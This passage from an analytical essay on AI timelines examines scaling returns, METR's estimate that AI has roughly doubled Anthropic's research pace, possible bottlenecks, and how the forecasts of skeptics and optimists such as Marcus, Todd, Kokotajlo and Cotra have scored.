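A limit on spending would therefore delay a thousandfold increase by less than two years, if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. Algorithms may matter even more than this, because Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated the computing power used in its training runs. If they overestimated the computing power behind each gain, they also underestimated the return on it.

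The last row of the table is still too optimistic. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly if the supply stopped growing. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Have the returns shrunk?

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still getting better. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose from 37% to 40% and then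 to 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss figures and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

These figures give both sides some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Skeptics who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining had stalled were therefore roughly right about OpenAI, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. But the models still improved enormously in those years through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and progress in pretraining then resumed. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka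 (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, interprets the figures as confirmation that pretraining never hit a lasting limit.

The size of the jump may be misleading. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, so a model trained on more code of that kind could score better without being more capable in general. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the figures may not correct for this. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

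### The case against reinforcement learning

According to an argument from October 2025, reinforcement learning scales far worse than pretraining. The argument starts from charts that OpenAI released with o1 and o3, which show scores on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics contest. Letting a model reason about 100 times as long raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

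Labs got good results from this inefficient method because they started out spending almost nothing on it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and reinforcement learning costs 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. Once both cost 100, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. xAI suggested in July 2025 that the two costs were already equal for Grok 4. According to the argument's estimate, labs had scaled reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase, which might bring an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would multiply the cost of training by hundreds of thousands.

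On this argument, models would make perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and then cheap gains would end. Progress would depend increasingly on letting models think longer, which users have to pay for each time, and AGI would take longer to arrive.

The slowdown has not happened so far. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, METR's 50% time horizon grew roughly elevenfold, from 3.6 hours to about a work week. The more cautious forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, could still come true by the end of 2027.

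The prediction about the cost of thinking has a mixed record. OpenAI's researchers run agents that would cost thousands of dollars a day at list prices, which fits the expected shift toward paying for use. But letting a model think longer was expensive mainly when the method was new, and the price of a given result has since fallen steeply. The cost of a good score on ARC-AGI-1, for example, dropped almost 400-fold in a year.

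The charts may well have been accurate about o1 and o3. Labs don't publish how much reinforcement learning they use, so outsiders can't tell whether the curve still has the same slope. The forecast went wrong because it assumed that the method's efficiency was fixed and that pretraining would stay stalled. Any calculation that extends one year's scaling curve has the same weakness, including those that support optimistic forecasts.

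### Is the method itself the limit?

The claim that language models can't reach human level at any size has considerable support among researchers. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

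The survey shows that doubts about scaling were not a fringe view, but it is weaker evidence of how far away AGI is. The respondents were self-selected, and the question gave no date and did not define a current approach. Someone who regarded reasoning models or agents with written memory as new approaches could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years. The survey also predates nearly all the results of 2026.

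A larger survey did ask for dates. Its median estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the previous survey's, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND.

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are the best-known critics of language models as a route to AGI, but they disagree about what should replace them. Scott Alexander summarizes their views in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but not from language models. He prefers "world models", networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, including the effects of their own actions. Marcus expects AGI to combine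 deep learning with something else, and he has long favored symbolic software, which works with explicit rules and facts.

The evidence on LeCun's view is mixed. When the best models now fail easy questions, it is mostly because they misread images, and reasoning longer hardly helps, as one might expect if learning mainly from text leaves a gap. Yet Astra needed fewer actions than people did to work out unfamiliar games, a task that requires predicting the effects of one's own actions. Models broadly like today's can evidently learn some of what LeCun wants a world model to supply.

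Marcus's view is harder to test. An agent that writes a proof and has Lean check every step already combines a neural network with symbolic software. If that is the kind of combination he has in mind, the new paradigm is already in commercial use, and he was right about what was needed but wrong about how far away it was. If it isn't, he would need to say what would count. Continual learning, the ability skeptics most often say is missing, raises the same problem, because it is unclear whether having a model keep written notes is a new method or a refinement of the old one.

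### Would a new paradigm take long?

Alexander argues that even if the critics are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, this doesn't put it far off. He lists the landmark advances that led to today's systems and asks how far back researchers would have to go to find the right alternative. LeCun and Marcus mostly object to language models and the transformer, the 2017 network design behind them. Alexander thinks AGI will almost certainly use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well.

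He then estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years so far will probably last about T more. The chance that the next paradigm comes within t years is

t / (T + t)

The formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait between one paradigm and the next. If that wait lasts L years and a fraction u of it has passed, then L = T/u, and u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The next paradigm comes within t years if L is at most T + t, which means that u is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), which simplifies to t/(T + t).

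Counting from the transformer, nine years ago, the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. The result depends heavily on the starting landmark.

| Last advance of the required size | Years ago | Chance of another within 3 years | Years until the chance reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 60% | 0.7 |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 | 25% | 3 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 5.3 |
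| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 5% | 20 |

Alexander uses 2017 and 2010 as starting points, and concludes that even people who think AGI needs an advance that large should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years. 2017 is a reasonable starting point for LeCun, who accepts deep learning. Whether it is reasonable for Marcus is less clear, because adding a component that isn't a neural network to deep learning might be a bigger step than any on the list.

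The formula also assumes that we know nothing about the wait except how long it has lasted. We can test it on Alexander's own dates. In 1970, three years after multi-layer networks, it would have given an even chance of a new paradigm within three years, but the next one took 40. In 2009, after 42 years without a new paradigm, it would have given only a 7% chance of one within three years, but modern deep learning arrived the following year. Three or four events are too few to show whether the formula is well calibrated, but it clearly gives no warning of a long gap or a boom.

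Another method is to assume that paradigms arrive at a constant average rate. One arrived in the 16 years after 2010, and two arrived in the 59 years after 1967. Those rates imply a 17% and a 10% chance of a new paradigm within three years. Alexander's 25% is therefore on the high side if AI research is no more productive today than it used to be.

He has good reason to think the field is more productive overall. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, but in most fields growth in the number of researchers has roughly made up for this. AI has grown unusually fast. The wait could be measured in years of researchers' work instead of calendar years. If the field grows by about 23% a year, the next three years will contain as much work as the last nine, and the same formula gives 50%.

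A new paradigm might also fail to lead to AGI. The formula estimates the chance of another advance as big as the transformer, and on the critics' view, the transformer itself did not lead to AGI. If the next advance had an even chance of supplying what is missing, the 25% would fall to about 12%. Developers would also need time to scale it up. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but Alexander expects a much shorter delay next time because the data centers already exist. A one-year delay would leave two years for the discovery, and the formula gives an 18% chance of one in that time.

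People usually recognize a paradigm only in hindsight. The transformer was introduced in 2017 as a design for machine translation, and few people then knew what it would lead to. The next paradigm may already have been published without being recognized, which would shorten the remaining wait.

Alexander also argues that labs will look seriously for new paradigms only when the old one stops working. He expects them to then try proposals they already have, and scaling to continue from where it left off after a few months of confusion. Something like this has happened once already. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but reasoning models kept overall progress going. That doesn't guarantee it will happen again, and reasoning models were a fairly small change to language models, not a replacement for them. Still, this episode is better evidence of how today's labs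 respond to a slowdown than the drought after 1967, when the field had a tiny fraction of their money and computers.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The search for better methods may also be speeding up because AI now does some of it. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. To make the estimate, METR staff spent 11 weeks inside the company, from August to October 2026, studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. The most detailed summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), notes that the estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

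The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and that the pace otherwise didn't change. The unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain.

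METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If its pace has instead risen to 1.4 times the old one, AI has added about a third of the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

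Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted material, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It told METR that the material could help other AI developers. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It therefore had an interest in how the findings looked. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company. The doubling is best treated as the judgment of well-informed outsiders, supported by one published index.

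In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### From faster research to faster progress

A forecast that extends past progress assumes a constant pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, improvements that would have taken ten years take five. This applies both to people who expect AGI from incremental progress and to skeptics who accept that progress is steady but think AGI is still far off. Some forecasters shortened their timelines as soon as the assessment came out.

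Cotra (2026) works out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall progress doubles in speed, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more. Capabilities grow through both training compute and better algorithms, but AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms. Algorithms therefore have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speedup AI caused.

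Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI hasn't given them more of it. If work and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the amount of work, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Faster research also uses up good ideas sooner, which further increases the work needed. Cotra tentatively estimates that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as productive. Staff at Anthropic report a figure of about 12 times, but METR's developer trial is a reason to give such reports little weight.

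If AI keeps getting better at research, better models could speed up the work on still better ones. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Whether anything like that happens depends on which bottlenecks appear.

### What could still slow it down

Computing power for experiments is the most discussed bottleneck. Some economists expected it to cancel out almost any gain from faster researchers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling without faster growth in computing power rules out that extreme view, but that a shortage could still limit progress later. He considers computing power the most plausible bottleneck.

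A small calculation shows why the doubling can't settle the matter. Under Cotra's square-root rule, more work always brings more progress. Suppose instead that 30% of the time it takes to make a discovery is spent waiting for experiments, and AI speeds up only the other 70%. If AI makes the work L times as fast, discoveries come this many times as fast:

1 / (0.7/L + 0.3)

| Speedup of the researchers' work | Discovery rate, square-root rule | Discovery rate, 30% waiting |
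|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.3 times |

At a tenfold speedup, the two rules give nearly the same result, and both fit METR's estimate. At a hundredfold speedup, one predicts runaway progress, while the other has almost reached its ceiling. The 30% figure is invented, and researchers could find ways to learn more from each experiment, but we still can't predict how an acceleration will end from evidence of its early stage.

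Another possible bottleneck is that some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a new network design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient at a large one. Faster researchers would still have to wait for bigger computers to benefit much from such a design. Davidson thinks this makes only a small difference, but his view rests on a guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

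Judgment could be a bottleneck too. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". The acceleration was measured on well-specified tasks, so it may overstate progress on work with unclear goals. AI may also help less with finding a new paradigm than with refining the current one, because it remains weakest, compared with experts, at choosing a promising direction.

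Any of these bottlenecks could matter without stopping progress. Davidson thinks an explosive feedback loop is far from inevitable, but expects fully automated AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without one.

### Responsible skepticism

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates disputes about where AI is heading from disputes about how fast and how far it will go. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" which holds that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterward. Williams doubts all three claims as stated, but he accepts that capabilities are growing rapidly and doesn't confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. He calls this position "responsible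 AI scepticism".

One of his reasons is that extraordinary claims need unusually strong evidence, and the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest change in human history. That is a good reason to doubt a forecast of superintelligence within a year, which requires today's acceleration to compound without meeting any of the bottlenecks. It is a much weaker reason to expect scaling to stall, because a stall would also depart from the recent record.

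Williams concedes that no argument he knows of refutes the superintelligence perspective. He thinks the best ones show at most that AI will take over its own development more slowly, that its abilities will be more uneven, and that society will change more gradually than believers expect. He therefore thinks skeptics must accept that the "crazy AI people" might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

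## How skeptical and optimistic forecasts have scored

Skeptics and optimists have both made many predictions about AI with specific dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the two sides. But the choice of which predictions to count can easily distort the comparison. For example, the website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes a 1965 forecast by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The site lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often optimists were right.

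### What makes a forecast scorable

To score a forecast, we need an event that people can check, a date and a probability. "AI will keep making reasoning errors" has no date and no threshold for how many errors would count, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. Without a probability, we can't tell someone who was nearly certain from someone who thought the odds were slightly better than even.

A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened:

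penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast gets 0 and the worst possible one gets 1. Answering 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%. The squared-error penalty for that forecast is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95 out of a possible 1. The penalty would have been 0.0005 if AI had not reached gold-medal level.

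The scoring rule rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If you believe an event has probability q but announce p, your expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. But a single bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 tries. We need many forecasts by the same people to judge how well they forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

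Superforecasters are people who consistently beat their peers in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), they make up about 1.5% of an already self-selected group. Between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another.

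By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. The table adds the Brier penalty for each probability, treating every result as a yes-or-no question.

| Result | Superforecasters | Penalty | Experts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
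| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups would have done better by answering 50% to all four questions. The experts were less wrong, but it is hard to say by how much, because the same improvement in language models raised all four scores. If the four results were independent, together they would be about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. If they count as a single result, the ratio is only about 2.5.

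Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts also expected more from climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts there less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

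Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress in more than one tournament. Sarma and colleagues describe contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margins. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

### Todd's scorecard

Todd covers a more recent period, the 18 months to October 2026. Many of his numbers come from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

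| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most: 3 hours by end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
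| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | Median of over 1,000 researchers: about 2054. Todd: 7% by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel but still expected slower progress than there was. His 7% forecast on the math problem gets a penalty of 0.86, almost as bad as the superforecasters' penalty on the Olympiad. He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is exponential, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can look out of reach not long before AI masters it.

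Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

The choice of questions probably favors optimists. Half the rows in the table are about mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and AI has improved fastest. Questions about household robots or unsupervised office work would have made skeptics look better. Todd does mention that caution was right on one subject, the economy. Most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. As with the tournament, several of the misses reflect a single mistake, doubting that the faster trend would continue.

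*2025 in AI predictions* chose forecasts differently and got the opposite result. It reviewed notable public statements about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. It also notes that people who expect little to happen rarely announce it. A panel avoids that bias because everyone answers the same questions, although someone still has to choose them. The two findings are compatible because the boldest public predictions were too high and the typical informed guess was too low.

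### Two skeptics' records

Gary Marcus has made more claims tied to dates than most skeptics. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made some of the most specific ones in *A Bear Case* in March 2025.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: investment will dry up unless AI becomes reliable | Failed so far |
| Marcus, 2022: human-level AI is "likely decades away" | Not yet due |
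| Marcus, early 2025: no AGI in 2025 | Came true |
| Marcus, early 2025: no system will do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet during 2025 | Came true |
| Marcus, late 2025: no AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
| Ruthenis: FrontierMath will probably be beaten by the end of 2025 | Failed, because AI was slower |
| Ruthenis: GPT-5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements | Failed |
| Ruthenis: longer reasoning probably won't lead to "math being solved" | Failed on most readings |
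| Ruthenis: language models will be useful tools in the 2030s, but not AGI | Not yet due |

In his 2022 *Scientific American* article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus cited GPT-3's struggles with basic arithmetic and programs that misdescribed pictures. Later models have overcome the arithmetic problem, but misdescribing pictures is still the most common reason the best models fail easy questions. Marcus also said that investment would dry up if AI stayed unreliable. In his *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he maintained that the old weaknesses persisted but admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". If he is right about the weaknesses, his investment forecast was wrong, because AI stayed unreliable and investment did not dry up.

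In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. That is a good record, but he mostly predicted that things would not change much. For example, he expected few radiologists to lose their jobs, driverless cars to stay in a modest number of cities, and AI to replace less than 10% of the workforce. Predicting no change was also hard to beat in the 2022 tournament. His prediction of no AGI in 2025 earns little credit because nearly everyone agreed with it, with Elon Musk the main exception. Other predictions were too vague to be proven wrong, such as "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI".

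Marcus did worse when he dismissed a specific advance. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy".

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage on the ten tasks runs until the end of 2027. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus pays $2,000 if AI can do eight of them, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus could sensibly have accepted with nearly any view, so the bet is much stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

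On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the next day. One task is to learn almost any new video game within hours, and Astra's results on unfamiliar games make Marcus's count harder to defend. But three of the tasks call for a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, and Brundage needs AI to do at least one of these to win, even if it does the other seven.

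*A Bear Case* was partly right. Ruthenis expected pretraining to bring steeply diminishing returns, and he was roughly right about OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2. But he was wrong to expect only subtle improvements, because reinforcement learning made up for the diminishing returns. He might reply that by GPT-6 he meant a model trained with about 10,000 times more computing power, which Astra may not be. But that would make the forecast look worse, since AI would have made the leap without the extra computing power.

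Ruthenis also said that if math were "solved", it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. He didn't define "solved", and some famous problems remain open, but AI's solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of others surely come close to what he had in mind. His forecast for the 2030s is not yet due, but by his own test it has lost much of its support. He was only about 80% confident in the overall picture, and even then he guessed that the missing insights were just five to 15 years away.

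Other skeptics predict that companies, rather than the technology, will fail. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the predictions of Zitron, a widely cited critic who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% the following year.

### When is 0.1% justified?

The Effective Altruism Forum post that put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand can't be scored yet either. Its Brier score will hardly differ from that of a less extreme forecast. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the penalty is 0.000001 for a forecast of 0.1% and 0.0001 for a forecast of 1%. If it does, both get nearly the maximum penalty.

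AI's long history of failing to reach human level can't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Under Lindy's law, the formula Scott Alexander applied to new paradigms, a field that has gone about 70 years without success has roughly a 9% chance of succeeding in the next seven. For the chance to be 0.1%, the field would need to have gone about 7,000 years without success.

A specific argument could justify a limit of 0.1%, but it would have to be almost certainly correct. If you think there is a 5% chance that your reasoning contains a mistake, and a 10% chance that AGI arrives in time if it does, that alone implies a 0.5% chance of AGI, five times the stated limit. The post relied partly on the claim that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea, and the proofs of 2026 have made that claim very hard to defend.

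Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes the kind of argument that would justify giving AGI a very low probability. We know that no tower will reach the moon because physics rules it out. Nobody has found a comparable law for language models, and people have only named things they expect the models not to do. Carlini, a computer scientist who was about to join Anthropic, had done the same. Until about 2021 he was fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word couldn't produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He advises skeptics to name now a capability that would change their minds if AI achieved it. A very strict definition of AGI could also justify a very low probability, but the forecast would then tell us little about whether AI can take over most work.

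### Missed dates on the optimistic side

The most famous optimistic forecast to miss came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) uses 2021 as the deadline and counts the forecast as missed. Radiologists do more than read scans, so software that reads scans well would not be enough to replace them.

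Both optimists and skeptics misjudged driverless cars. Optimists expected them to be everywhere years ago, while Marcus complained in 2022 that companies had promoted them but "never delivered". By the start of 2025 they had arrived, though much later and in fewer places than their makers had promised, and Marcus was predicting only that they would stay limited to a modest number of cities.

Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025. During 2025 he said that if superintelligence didn't arrive that year, it would arrive the next year "for sure". In August 2026 he said AI would be superhuman at anything digital by the end of 2027. In the 28 months between the first and last of these forecasts, the predicted date moved 24 months later. The forecast for 2026 has a few weeks left, but Musk's newer date suggests that he no longer believes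 it. If we take "for sure" to mean 100%, that forecast will receive the maximum penalty of 1 if it fails.

Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judges the prediction false in any relevant sense, since lines of code are a poor measure of programming.

Scores for fixed dates can be misleading, though, because they don't measure how far off a forecaster's timing was. In 2024 Aidan McLau, whose forecast is in the same collection, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so he gets a penalty of 0.36. A researcher who expected such a result around 2054 would have put the chance for 2025 near zero and received a nearly perfect score. But AI solved one in September 2026, so McLau was off by about nine months and the researcher by 28 years. To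 see this difference, we have to score the same people on several dates.

### Kokotajlo and the AI 2027 team

Daniel Kokotajlo published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him year by year in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had expected chatbots to earn back their training costs in 2023. For 2025, he predicted that researchers would focus more on letting models run longer than on making them bigger, using what he called "bureaucracies", which people now call agent frameworks. He described 2026 as the age of the AI assistant, with no effect on economic growth yet.

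He also got several things wrong. The chip shortage he expected to ease in 2024 got worse. He imagined that developers would train assistants on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming and math problems. His biggest miss was expecting AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate worlds for liberals and conservatives.

This is an impressive record for 2021, but we can't give the essay a Brier score because it was a story without probabilities. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so readers have to decide which parts matter. The essay is also subject to a selection effect, since few people would remember it if it had turned out badly.

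Kokotajlo and several co-authors then published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario, and that revenue has grown faster. The team has repeatedly revised its dates.

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that can do all the work of the best programmers: about 2028 |
| Later in 2025 (Eli Lifland's model) | Automated coder: May 2031. Superhuman AI researcher: March 2032 |
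| August 2026 (Kokotajlo) | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 (all the authors) | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

They define a superhuman AI researcher as one good enough that a company would prefer it to the best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes the latest change mainly to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speedup that large by November at under 4%.

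Good forecasters should change their forecasts after a surprise, but moving from 2028 to the early 2030s and then to 2027 within 20 months shows how loosely the evidence constrains the date. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a similar swing among experts in general, who became skeptical of early dates during 2025 and then suddenly changed their minds in early 2026.

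Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several simple extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028. These share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. That means relying on the model in cases to which it had assigned very low probability. The new forecast is at least easy to score. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

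### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the long-run trend to the end of the year gave slightly under 20. She went higher because progress might have sped up.

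METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already about 12 hours. The error bars were very wide, but the model also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in the test set that would take people more than eight hours. Cotra took both results as reasons to think her forecast was too low, and in early March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

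The latest estimate, about a work week, lies between her two forecasts. It is near the top of her January range, so that forecast was too low, but not absurdly so. If the horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since Astra's release, it will be roughly 85 hours at the end of December, which would make her March guess slightly too high. But METR's estimates are too rough at this length to be sure.

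In January Cotra also listed ten tasks AI might do by the end of the year, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. It had probably made a simple visual novel and was close to making a coherent four-minute video, but she was unsure whether it could organize a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably written a publishable math paper, but organizing a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

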